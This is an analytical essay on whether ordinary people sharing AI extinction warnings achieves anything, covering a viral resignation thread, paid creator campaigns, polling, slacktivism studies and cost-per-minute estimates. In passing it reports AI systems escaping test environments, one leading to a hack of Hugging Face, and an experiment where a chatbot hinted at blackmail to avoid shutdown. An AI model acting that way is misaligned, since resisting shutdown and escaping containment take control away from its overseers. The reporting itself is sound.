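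Coxon's colleagues also backed the claim in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios said his reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. These public statements resemble the preference cascade that da Rui and Fournes hope for, in which one person speaking openly makes it safer for others to speak.

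But the causation could run the other way, since people have more reason to comment on a post that everyone is already discussing. Distinguishing the two would require hourly view counts from before and after Hubinger's reply. Support from colleagues isn't always enough, either. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Lichtenberg, neither that letter nor the earlier resignations brought as immediate a response from politicians of both parties.

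Coxon told Wired that the explanation was timing, because AI systems had recently escaped from their test environments. Engagious's focus groups support the idea that such incidents make catastrophe more believable. However, most participants, who met in July and August, hadn't heard about the escape that ended in the hacking of Hugging Face. Unless the news spread widely in the following weeks, it could have had this effect on only a minority of Coxon's readers.

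Lichtenberg also attributes the timing partly to growing opposition to data centres. Several pollsters found that opposition became the majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing. Anger about electricity bills may make people more willing to share an attack on AI companies, even though it doesn't make extinction more plausible. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, so on this account a few months' difference in timing mattered a great deal.

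Press coverage helped too. Coxon gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting the thread, had a Wikipedia article by the next day, and spoke to Axios, Wired and Time. A private individual can't arrange that. But newspapers also covered Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, and Leike left OpenAI amid heavy coverage of its boardroom disputes, so coverage alone doesn't produce this kind of response.

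Chance could account for part of the gap. Lichtenberg notes that cascades, including the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe, can start for arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts happen to amplify a post early. A simple model gives a sense of how much luck could do. Suppose resignation posts are equally good, but their audiences are so uneven that each doubling of the view count halves the number of posts that reach it. The most-viewed post then has at least *k* times the views of the runner-up with probability

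P = 1/*k*

Coxon's post had about 16 times as many views as Leike's. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, or more often if audiences are more uneven than this estimate assumes. The comparison also assumes that X distributed posts the same way in 2024 and 2026, although its algorithm changed repeatedly.

Three posts are too few to tell this many explanations apart. Timing and the colleagues' support seem the most plausible, because they distinguish Coxon from Sharma, who left the same company seven months earlier. But even someone who knew about the timing and the support in advance would have had little reason to predict 100 million views.

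### What ordinary reposters added

Little public data shows how much of this attention came from ordinary people reposting. Sharma's post offers a rough upper limit, because Lichtenberg gives its reposts (about 5,000) as well as its views:

views per repost ≤ 1,000,000/5,000 = 200

Even if reposts had produced every view, each would have brought in only 200 views on average. The true average must be lower, since some views came from Sharma's own followers and X's recommendations. A few reposters with large followings probably brought in much of the rest, so the typical repost brought in even fewer.

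Lichtenberg and Axios report no repost count for Coxon. At Sharma's ratio of reposts to views, 100 million views would correspond to about 500,000 reposts. Those reposters might have been essential as a group, but losing any one of them would have reduced the post's views by at most 0.0002% on average. An early repost that brought the thread to a celebrity's attention could have mattered much more, though nobody could have known in advance which repost that would be.

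Reposting such a popular thread on X also adds few new readers, because most people who see the repost would have come across the thread anyway. People who don't use X are a better audience. If 90% of a sharer's contacts on X would have seen Coxon's warning anyway, but only half of the relatives in a family group chat would have, each relative who sees it is five times as likely as an X contact to be someone who would otherwise have missed it (50% against 10%). These percentages are invented, and television and newspapers also covered the story, so the real advantage could be smaller.

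The norm claim gives a different reason to join in. People can learn whether their colleagues are worried from two sentences a colleague writes about Coxon's resignation, but not from a hundred million views. A comment in the sharer's own words shows worry more clearly than a bare repost, which might only mean that the sharer found the story interesting.

### Paying creators

Campaign groups have found that paying people who already have large audiences is a more dependable way to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the results for ControlAI. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and the group also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science programme hosted by Hank Green, which drew 1.8 million. Together, the two videos had more than 400 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's own channel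 in 2025 and 2026.

Other groups are doing the same on a larger scale. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects that make content about AI safety, and its application form mentions spending $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of the content they made in that time be about AI's effects on society.

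These campaigns follow Watts and colleagues' advice to buy a large first audience. They also get around homophily, because viewers who subscribed for science or book recommendations didn't choose to hear about AI. One fellow, Janet Oganah, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. This audience probably overlaps little with an AI safety campaigner's friends.

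The message often changes for new audiences. Oganah mostly discusses AI in relation to work and jobs, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that videos backed by AI safety groups don't always mention the direst forecasts. Some cover the speed of progress or the odd behaviour of existing systems. The total views of all sponsored videos would therefore overstate how many people heard that AI might cause extinction.

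Viewers who know that a campaign paid for a video also can't infer much from it about the creator's own fears. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the range of views on AI deserved serious attention, but said, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". An unpaid post by a friend reaches far fewer people, but it is more credible evidence that somebody is worried, and the norm claim depends on such evidence.

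These campaigns change what is most useful for an individual to share. The creator's subscribers will see the video anyway, so a sharer can help by reaching people who don't follow the channel and choosing a video whose maker those people would trust. According to Spartz and colleagues' experiment, a high view count may also make concern look slightly more common, though views that a campaign has paid for are poor evidence of public opinion.

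### "Blackmail" and "murder"

Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the fellows in Berkeley about a video that had flopped. It covered an experiment at Anthropic in which a chatbot hinted at blackmail to stop people from switching it off. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video then reached 10 million views on a channel with about 300,000 subscribers.

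The new title may not have caused all of that growth. Spartz changed the title of only one video, and YouTube's algorithm sometimes starts recommending an old video for other reasons. A proper test would show each title to randomly chosen viewers over the same period. Still, it's plausible that a title about murder attracts more clicks than one about blackmail.

The word came from a detail that Spartz found deep in Anthropic's research paper. But the title shifted attention from the behaviour the video was first about to a more shocking one, and had no room to explain that the events took place in an experiment. This matters for sharing because, as Sundar and colleagues found, most Facebook shares of links come from people who haven't clicked them first. If people are just as unlikely to click on the video, many will learn only that an AI tried to murder someone, and might reasonably think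 it happened outside a laboratory.

Creators who keep whichever title gets the most clicks will drift towards more alarming titles, even if they never write anything false. ControlAI's collaborations include a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". People who share AI risk content also share its title under their own names. A friend who clicks on a story about murder and finds that it describes a contrived test may trust the next warning less, even if that warning is sound.

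A sharer can fix much of this with a caption that says what happened and where, such as "In a safety test, a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being switched off." The caption should also say whose opinion a forecast is, because a post that presents extinction as settled science is inaccurate even if the danger is real. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, but Hubinger and others inside the companies disagree.

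Lurid content also gives opponents an argument. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, industry figures including OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That doesn't establish why the attack happened, but critics can use it to associate everyone who shares such warnings with violence.

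### Whether opinion changed

Several polls in September 2026 found widespread fear of AI, but that alone does not show that Coxon caused it. A poll can show a change in opinion only if the pollster had asked the same question, in the same words, before 8 September.

YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction, asking how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The results from before Coxon's post come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

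| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |

The recent polls each surveyed about 1,100 people, so differences of less than five or six points between two polls could easily be due to chance. Concern clearly rose between late 2024 and spring 2026, well before Coxon resigned, but it ended up little higher than in November 2023. The last two results are statistically indistinguishable.

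In September 2026, YouGov found concern at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. It compared these figures with 2023, so they don't show whether concern rose after Coxon's post. If moderates fall between the two groups, overall concern was between 44% and 61%, which is consistent with either no change since the spring or a large rise.

The Quinnipiac University Poll has repeatedly asked Americans a broader question, whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted from 19 to 23 March, 55% expected more harm than good, up from 44% in April 2025. A second poll with the same title, released on 30 September, found 53%. The interviews for that second poll very probably followed Coxon's post, since Quinnipiac released the March results a week after the last interview.

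This is the best before-and-after comparison available, and it shows no increase. If both polls had the March poll's margin of error (3.3 points), a rise of more than about three points is unlikely. But the question is about daily life, and someone who had just learned that AI researchers fear extinction by 2030 might still expect chatbots to be useful day to day until then.

The Quinnipiac University Poll also found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Most or all of the 28-point gap between this and the 45% in YouGov's spring poll could come from differences in the questions rather than a change in opinion. Quinnipiac's "threaten human survival" is weaker than YouGov's "cause the end of the human race". YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out YouGov's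 undecided respondents raises its figure to 55% (45/82), which removes ten points of the gap.

Two other September polls have the same limitation.

- Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.
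- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Without matching questions from before 8 September, these figures describe opinion after Coxon's post but can't show that the post changed it.

YouGov headlined its poll of 18–21 September with the claim that concerns about AI "are rising quickly". This is some evidence of a change, but the poll summary compares Democrats, Independents and Republicans rather than dates, so it doesn't show when the rise began. Attitudes had been worsening for some time. Semafor reported on a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which nearly four in ten Americans believed AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, up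 from 73% in 2025. In August, McClain and Park reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to one thread. News about rogue AI agents appeared at the same time, and Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower development. The polls also came out within about three weeks of the post, too soon to show whether any change lasted.

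National polls could also miss an effect that campaigners would consider a major success. If 30 million American adults saw Coxon's warning and one in ten of them became newly concerned about extinction, that would be three million people but only about 1.1% of the adult population, far too small a change for a poll of 1,000 or 2,000 people to detect. The flat Quinnipiac result is therefore evidence against a sweeping change in public opinion, but it doesn't rule out a change in the views of millions of people. The effect of an ordinary person's post would be far too small to find in national polls.

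### Whether the warnings advertise AI

A common objection is that warnings of doom help the companies they criticise by making AI sound immensely powerful. In the Fortune article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues that companies worth trillions need investors and customers to believe their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

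People usually respond to such warnings by questioning the motive. Coxon wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" and, according to Gizmodo, had left before any Anthropic shares vested, so would not gain from a higher share price. Hinton left Google to speak freely. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% called the warnings marketing.

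This answers the accusation of dishonesty but not Serazio's argument, which applies whether or not the advertising is intentional. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real. The question is then whether warnings make people more eager to use AI or to restrain it.

The polls fit both possibilities. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives rose 11 points, but the share who had used it for research rose 14 points, to 51%, so people can evidently fear a technology and still adopt it. Other results suggest that the warnings, if they are advertising, have not won AI companies the public's goodwill. In the Politico poll, 48% of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 74% had little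 or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

David Sacks, an ally of the AI industry and formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI accuse AI safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic over its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees a real risk that many advocates are too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

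An experiment could test the objection by showing people either an extinction warning or an unrelated article, then measuring their support for regulation and how much they would pay for an AI subscription. Until someone runs it, people sharing AI risk content can reduce the risk of free advertising by choosing what they share. A post about a failed safety test is less like an advertisement than one that dwells on how astonishing the next model will be, particularly if it also names a rule that the company opposes.

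## Whether people who share go on to do more

Sharing AI risk content can also affect the person who posts it. Someone who shares a warning may be more willing to write to a politician afterwards, or may feel that they have done their part. Either effect changes what the share is worth:

net value of a share = effect on viewers + (change in the sharer's chance of giving costlier help × value of that help)

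Suppose a letter to a politician achieves as much as 50 shares do by reaching viewers. If sharing a post makes someone two percentage points less likely to write a letter, the expected loss (0.02 × 50 = 1) cancels the share's effect on viewers. If it makes them two points more likely to write one, the share is worth twice as much. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a change in the sharer's own behaviour, too small for anyone to notice, could matter as much as the effect on viewers.

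### Looking good and staying consistent

There are good reasons to expect either effect. People like others to think well of them, and a public show of support can satisfy that wish with little effort. They then have less to gain from agreeing to a more demanding request. This is the worry behind the term "slacktivism", and charities share it. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* quotes a 2013 UNICEF advert: "Like us on Facebook, and we will vaccinate zero children against polio."

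People also like to act in line with their values and with what they have already said, so a small first step may make a larger one more likely. For example, someone who has told 200 friends that AI could cause human extinction may find it awkward to ignore an invitation to a meeting about it.

Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), in *The Nature of Slacktivism*, tested both ideas by varying whether other people could see the first step. They ran their first experiment shortly before Remembrance Day, when many Canadians wear a poppy to honour the war dead. They gave some passers-by a poppy to wear, others a poppy in an envelope, and a third group nothing. Someone further along then asked everyone for a donation. People with a poppy in an envelope gave more than people wearing one. Those wearing one didn't give clearly more than people who had no poppy.

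In further experiments, Kristofferson and colleagues replaced the poppy with other token acts of support, such as joining a Facebook group or signing a petition, and asked for volunteer time as well as money. Private supporters again helped more than public ones. The difference was smaller when people were prompted to think about how the cause matched their own values, or when they already had a strong connection to it.

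These results are milder than the usual charge of slacktivism. Public supporters did less than private supporters, but they didn't clearly do less than people who had shown no support. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to post. It suggests that posting publicly does little to prepare people to give more demanding help, but it doesn't show that posting makes them less likely to help.

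Research on moral licensing, in which people behave less well after doing something good, provides stronger evidence of harm. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimated effect was 0.51 standard deviations when other people were watching, and none (−0.01) when nobody was. An effect of 0.51 would move someone from the 50th percentile of good behaviour to about the 30th. The evidence for each finding is moderate. The experiments covered moral behaviour in general, so 0.51 isn't an estimate of the effect of a Facebook post.

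If reputation is the cause, the effect should depend on who sees the post. Friends from AI safety circles may admire someone for sharing a warning, while colleagues who think extinction is absurd probably won't. The risk that a post replaces more demanding help is then greatest when its readers already agree, and those readers also have the least to learn from it. Friends don't see a letter to a politician, so writing one does less for the sharer's reputation. A sharer can partly avoid the problem by writing the letter first and posting about it afterwards, so that any drop in effort comes after the more valuable step.

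Researchers disagree about whether committed people are more or less likely to stop at sharing. *Does Committing to Green Goals Always Lead to Impactful Action?* argues that posting can give dedicated environmentalists a premature feeling of completeness, because it confirms the identity they want before they have achieved anything. Kristofferson and colleagues found that a strong connection to a cause offered some protection against stopping there. Both could be right if feeling connected to a cause is different from wanting to be known as its champion, though an AI safety campaigner may feel both strongly.

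### A million members and $90,776

The best-known evidence against online activism comes from a Facebook group about Darfur, a region of Sudan where mass killings began in 2003. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) uses records of who joined the Save Darfur "Cause", who invited whom, and who donated through it. The records run from May 2007 to January 2010, by which time the group had 1,174,612 members.

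The group was very good at spreading. Other members had recruited 80.9% of the membership, so each member brought in an average of 0.81 others, which is the group's reproduction number *R*. At that rate, each person who joined independently led to about five members on average, including that person (1/(1 − 0.81)). A typical repost spreads far less, but an invitation is a direct request to one person, and these members had up to two and a half years to send them.

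The members gave only $90,776 in total, or under eight cents each. Lewis and colleagues calculated rates only for people who had joined in the first 689 days, so that everyone counted had had time to act. Of these, 72.19% never recruited anyone and 99.76% never donated. Almost half of those who did recruit brought in just one person. The group depended heavily on a few very active members. The most influential 1%, together with everyone who joined through them directly or indirectly, accounted for 63% of the membership and 47% of the money.

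Lewis and colleagues conclude that Facebook "conjured an illusion of activism". They point out that mail appeals usually get donations from 2% to 8% of recipients, while only 0.24% of the Facebook group's members donated, and that the Save Darfur campaign raised over $1 million by mail in one year.

The comparison is unfair to Facebook. A letter asks a particular person for money, often someone the charity has reason to think will give, while joining the group took one click. Members may also have donated by post or gone to a protest without Facebook recording it. Most importantly, the study has no data on similar people who never joined. Joining was a poor sign of further help, but without that data the study can't show whether it made members more or less helpful than they would otherwise have been.

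The odds of donating were about 3.6 times as high for members who had joined independently as for those who had been invited. Among invited members, the odds were about seven times as high if the person who invited them had donated. Donors may simply have generous friends, but the pattern is also consistent with people following the example of whoever invited them. Members who recruited many people tended to bring in slightly less generous ones, perhaps because they chose whom to invite less carefully.

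### Why active people do both

Survey results are much more favourable. *Twenty Years of Digital Media Effects on Civic and Political Participation* (Boulianne, 2018) combined studies covering 50 countries and more than 300,000 people, and found that digital media use was associated with greater participation in civic and political life. The association was small at first and became substantial over time. *Young people, digital media and engagement* (Boulianne and Theocharis, 2018) found that young people who joined political groups or signed petitions online were also much more likely to take part offline. The researchers say this undermines claims of slacktivism.

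In *The psychology of online activism and social movements*, Greijdanus, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found mixed evidence for slacktivism. Most studies reported that online and offline activism are positively related. One reason they give is that posts can mobilise other people to protest. A movement could therefore gain from its members' posts even if posting didn't lead those members to do more themselves.

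None of this shows that sharing leads the sharer to do more, because people who care about an issue do more of everything. Take 1,000 people, 100 of whom care strongly about AI risk. Suppose 60% of those 100 share warnings and 30% write to a politician, while among the other 900 only 5% share and 1% write. Suppose also that sharing has no effect on writing. The results are:

| | People | Number who write | Proportion who write |
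|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers | 60 + 45 = 105 | 18.45 | 17.6% |
| Everyone else | 40 + 855 = 895 | 20.55 | 2.3% |

Sharers are more than seven times as likely to write as everyone else, even though sharing had no effect on whether they wrote. If sharing had instead halved each sharer's chance of writing, 8.8% of sharers would write, still nearly four times the rate for everyone else. A strong positive association is therefore compatible with slacktivism, in which sharing makes people less likely to do more.

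Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show which behaviour came first. Oser and Boulianne (2020), in *Reinforcement effects between digital media use and political participation*, combined 38 such studies and found evidence that people who were already politically active went on to use digital media. Boulianne and Theocharis also found strong evidence for this direction among young people. These findings don't rule out that digital media use also increases political activity, but they mean that much of the association probably existed before anyone posted.

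### Inviting people to follow a campaign

Random assignment removes this problem. Foos, Kostadinov and colleagues (2020), in *Does Social Media Promote Civic Activism?*, worked with a new Bulgarian campaign to protect Black Sea beaches from development, much of it illegal. They recruited 527 ordinary Facebook users and 357 people from an environmental coalition's Facebook page. They randomly invited some to follow the campaign's own page and others to subscribe to an email newsletter with the same content. The rest received neither invitation.

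Just under 60% of people accepted, whichever invitation they got. Among the ordinary users, those who chose to follow the page were better educated, more adventurous and more likely to have been activists before. A survey comparing followers with other people would have found the usual positive association.

The campaign then posted about five times a week for eight weeks. People invited to the page were 13 percentage points more likely to recognise the campaign's logo than those who weren't, so they had noticed it. But they were no more likely to say they would join an environmental protest or could make a difference, and they knew no more about the environment. The results were similar for ordinary users and activists.

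The study was too small to rule out modest effects. It had a 68% chance of detecting a change of 0.25 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Even a smaller change would be a good result for a campaign. The outcomes were also self-reported.

People who followed the page became less likely to think that others appreciate environmental activism, which doesn't fit the norm claim. Foos and colleagues estimated 16 effects, so one could easily stand out by chance. But the page started with about 200 followers, which may have made the cause seem to have few supporters.

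Following a page is also more passive than sharing. The experiment tests the effect of receiving a campaign's posts, but someone who shares a warning under their own name might feel more committed to it.

### Asking followers to sign and repost

*When Treatments are Tweets* (Coppock, Guess and Ternovski, 2015) describes two 2014 experiments on Twitter followers of the League of Conservation Voters, an American environmental group. In both, the group publicly tweeted a request to sign a petition and pass it on, and sent a similar request by private message to some of its followers, chosen at random.

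| What followers could see | Signed, first experiment | Signed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Public tweet only | 0 of 3,687 | 0 of 3,495 |
| Public tweet and private message | 109 of 3,000 (3.6%) | 221 of 5,012 (4.4%) |

Nobody in the first row reposted the petition either, even though reposting is the easiest form of support and these people had chosen to follow an environmental organisation. Many of them probably never saw the tweet, and a group that tweeted the request repeatedly, rather than once, might have done better. A private message did get support, and it took little effort to send. Critics of slacktivism assume that low-effort online support is easy to get, which wasn't true here.

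In the second experiment, the researchers showed a button for tweeting the petition to a random half of the people who had just signed it. Of these, 45% tweeted it, compared with 10% of the other signers. A well-timed request can therefore make people much more likely to share a petition, but tweeting takes no more effort than signing, so this doesn't show that people go on to do harder things.

The wording of the private messages also mattered. Some called recipients "followers" and others called them "organizers" to suggest greater commitment. The button raised tweeting by 47 points among signers addressed as followers but by only 23 points among those addressed as organizers. "Organizer" may have sounded insincere or reminded people how much work organizing takes. A campaign may get more from someone who has shared one meme by simply asking for the next action than by telling them they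 are now an AI safety activist.

These experiments also tested the effect of signers' tweets. In the second experiment, the group's followers were two percentage points more likely to sign if they also followed a signer who had been shown the button. The estimated increase was 5.6 points for those who followed a signer who tweeted because of the button. A supporter's tweet may therefore get people to sign when the organisation's own tweet did not. However, the first experiment found no such effect, and Coppock and colleagues advise caution.

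Coppock and colleagues recorded signatures only from people who already followed the group, despite about 65 tweets of the link in each experiment. Sharing a request for action may therefore mobilize people who already agree, which suits the political aims of AI campaigns better than their aim of reaching new people.

### What is known about AI campaigners

No AI campaign group seems to have published figures that track supporters from a first share or online sign-up to an email, a meeting or a protest. Totals of members or of emails sent don't show whether the same people did both. It is therefore unknown whether PauseAI's five-minute tasks lead people towards its hour-long ones or take their place.

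The environmental and humanitarian cases apply only partly to AI risk. Giving money to Save Darfur was an obvious next step, but many AI warnings don't suggest one. That could make substitution less likely, since the post has no planned action to replace, but it also leaves people who want to act consistently with their post no clear way to do so. Voicing a fear of extinction can also hurt a person's social standing, unlike wearing a poppy. Someone who accepts that risk may come to see themselves as committed, or may decide after a few sarcastic replies to avoid the subject.

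PauseAI could use its sign-up page to test whether sharing a post makes people more likely to write to a politician. It could ask a random half of new supporters to share a post first and then write, and ask the other half only to write. If about 5% of people write, the group would need roughly 2,200 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. It should count letters rather than ask people whether they meant to write one, since the Facebook voting experiment had a much larger effect on whether people said they had voted than on whether they did.

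## Estimates of what one share contributes

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a single share of AI risk content achieves. The closest estimates are for professional videos, and they measure how much attention each dollar buys. The effect of an ordinary post can also be estimated in terms of attention, although some of the inputs have to be guesses.

### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

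The charity evaluator GiveWell compares what global health charities achieve per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, tried to do the same for YouTube channels about AI safety. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. When creators didn't supply their own data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that viewers watch a third of each video. The other terms are weights:

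- Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population. It is higher for people with more influence or more relevant skills.
- Qf, the fidelity of the message, covers how important a video's message is and how well the video conveys it. The average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber, scores 1. If two minutes of another video are worth one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.5.
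- Qm, the alignment of the message, runs from 1, for the message the evaluator most wants to spread, to −1, for its opposite.

Dividing by cost gives a channel's score. Costs include the creator's unpaid time, and income from adverts and sponsors counts against them.

For Miles's own channel, Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of $1 million, with an audience weight of 12. If Qm is also 1, the score is

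(31,600,000 × 12 × 1 × 1)/1,000,000 ≈ 379 per dollar

They estimated that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. For comparison, they calculated that a dollar spent on YouTube promotion or a Super Bowl advert buys about eight minutes, before any adjustment for quality.

Miles then corrected the inputs in a comment. The channel's watch time was 46.4 million minutes, and videos made for another channel, Computerphile, added about 97.3 million. Grants had come to only about $300,000. Those figures raise the score to about 5,700. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include ten years of Miles's time. At that cost, the score is about 1,700. The highest of these scores is 15 times the lowest, although all use the same quality weights.

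### Disputes over the measure

Watch time can be a poor guide to whether viewers change their minds or act. Abramovitch agreed in the comments that the real aim is to buy outcomes such as career changes, protests and letters to governments. One Siliconversations video, which relentlessly urged viewers to email their representatives, produced about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. According to another commenter, that was many more than ControlAI got from a collaboration with a far larger channel. A proposal on the funding site Manifund sought $14,800 to study how engagement relates to understanding, partly by observing eight watch parties of ten people each.

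Each additional minute a person watches may also matter less than the one before. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, even though the second would produce more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). Another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, and a TikTok account came first with six times the runner-up's figure.

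The quality weights are judgments, and people disagree widely about them. Abramovitch and Chen gave one creator's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, while its owner argued for 2.7. Miles's weight of 12 came partly from asking about 50 people, mostly at social gatherings in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them mentioned Miles. Giving a technical audience a high weight makes sense for recruiting researchers, but a campaign that wants voters to write to politicians might give that audience no extra weight.

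The formula also doesn't subtract viewers who would have heard the same argument from another channel, and channels on the same subject probably share many subscribers. As a rough correction, one commenter suggested that if a channel usually gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, only the extra 90,000 should count as new people.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has estimated the value of time spent watching its YouTube channel, AI in Context. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* reports that the first video got 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time, at a cost of 11 cents per hour watched. The second got 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours, at 39 cents per hour. The team guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. Viewing is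 worth less because viewers are less likely to be the people the organisation wants to advise, and because watching takes less effort than reading. This is partly offset because viewers are also less likely to have found the website by themselves.

Viewing equivalent to one hour of reading therefore cost between 33 cents and $33 for the first video. 80,000 Hours considered even the upper figure reasonable compared with its other programmes. But the team had no good data on whether the videos changed what anyone did. It also hadn't foreseen their success, and had expected the first to get 15,000 to 50,000 views.

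### An estimate for one public post

For an ordinary share, the simplest useful quantity is the time that people who aren't already convinced spend on the shared article or video:

minutes = a/(1 − R) × fraction who open it × fraction not convinced × minutes each

Here *a* is the number of people shown the original post, and dividing by 1 − *R* adds the exposures from reposts. The last column below shows how the middle estimate of 1.1 minutes changes when one input goes from its low value to its high value and the others are held fixed.

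| Input | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed | Result, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People shown the post | 20 | 50 | 200 | Assumed | 0.4 to 4.3 |
| Fraction who open it | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | Assumed | 0.3 to 5.4 |
| Fraction not convinced | 20% | 50% | 60% | Measured for the US public, assumed for friends | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Minutes each | 1 | 2 | 9 | Measured for other audiences | 0.5 to 4.9 |
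| *R* | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.33 | Measured repost rate, assumed audience | 1.0 to 1.5 |

The one- and two-minute reading times are close to the averages of 57 seconds for short articles and 123 seconds for long ones that the Existential Risk Observatory's founder gave in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post. Nine minutes is roughly the average watch time per view for both AI in Context videos. The values of *R* come from the Facebook experiment that hid some links shared by friends, in which seeing a link led about 0.17% of people to repost it.

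| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures, including reposts | 21 | 54 | 299 |
| People who open it | 0.1 | 1.1 | 30 |
| Minutes from people not convinced | 0.02 | 1.1 | 160 |

In the middle case, about one person opens the article, and there is an even chance that person was already convinced. The low case comes to about one second of attention, and the high case to two hours and 40 minutes. Both are unlikely, because every input would have to be unfavorable in the low case and favorable in the high case. Large audiences may also include a higher share of people who are already convinced.

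The fraction who open the post matters most, since its plausible range changes the result twentyfold, and it has the least evidence behind it. A sharer can measure it easily by posting links that count clicks. Ten posts seen by 50 people each should get about ten clicks if 2% of people open them, two or three at the low rate, and 50 at the high rate. Reposts hardly matter, so getting 50 friends to open an article is a better goal than making it go viral.

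The calculation is generous because it assumes that unconvinced friends are as likely to open a warning as worried ones, and that none of them would have read the same thing elsewhere. If a third of them would have, the middle estimate falls to about 0.7 minutes.

This estimate is too low in one respect, because it leaves out people who read the post without opening the link. If each of the 54 exposures gets two seconds of attention and half of the viewers aren't already convinced, that adds 0.9 minutes, nearly as much as the article contributes. A caption that gives the main argument could therefore almost double what a share achieves.

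### What the same attention would cost

At Abramovitch and Chen's price, a dollar of advertising buys eight minutes of viewing. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* gives an average of about 120 minutes per dollar spent on making videos. Some of those viewers are already convinced too. If half are, a dollar spent on adverts buys four minutes of viewing by people not yet convinced, and a dollar spent on production buys 60.

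| Spending that buys the same attention | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | half a cent | 27 cents | $40 |
| Video production | less than a tenth of a cent | 2 cents | $2.70 |

Pricing views instead of minutes gives similar or higher values. Akshyae Singh (2025), in *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, projects that paid creators would cost $3.90 to $5 per 1,000 views, and puts traditional advertising at $10 to $30. The middle case's 54 exposures are therefore worth 21 to 27 cents at creator prices, or 54 cents to $1.63 at advertising prices. These figures probably overstate the post's value, because scrolling past a post isn't quite the same as viewing a video.

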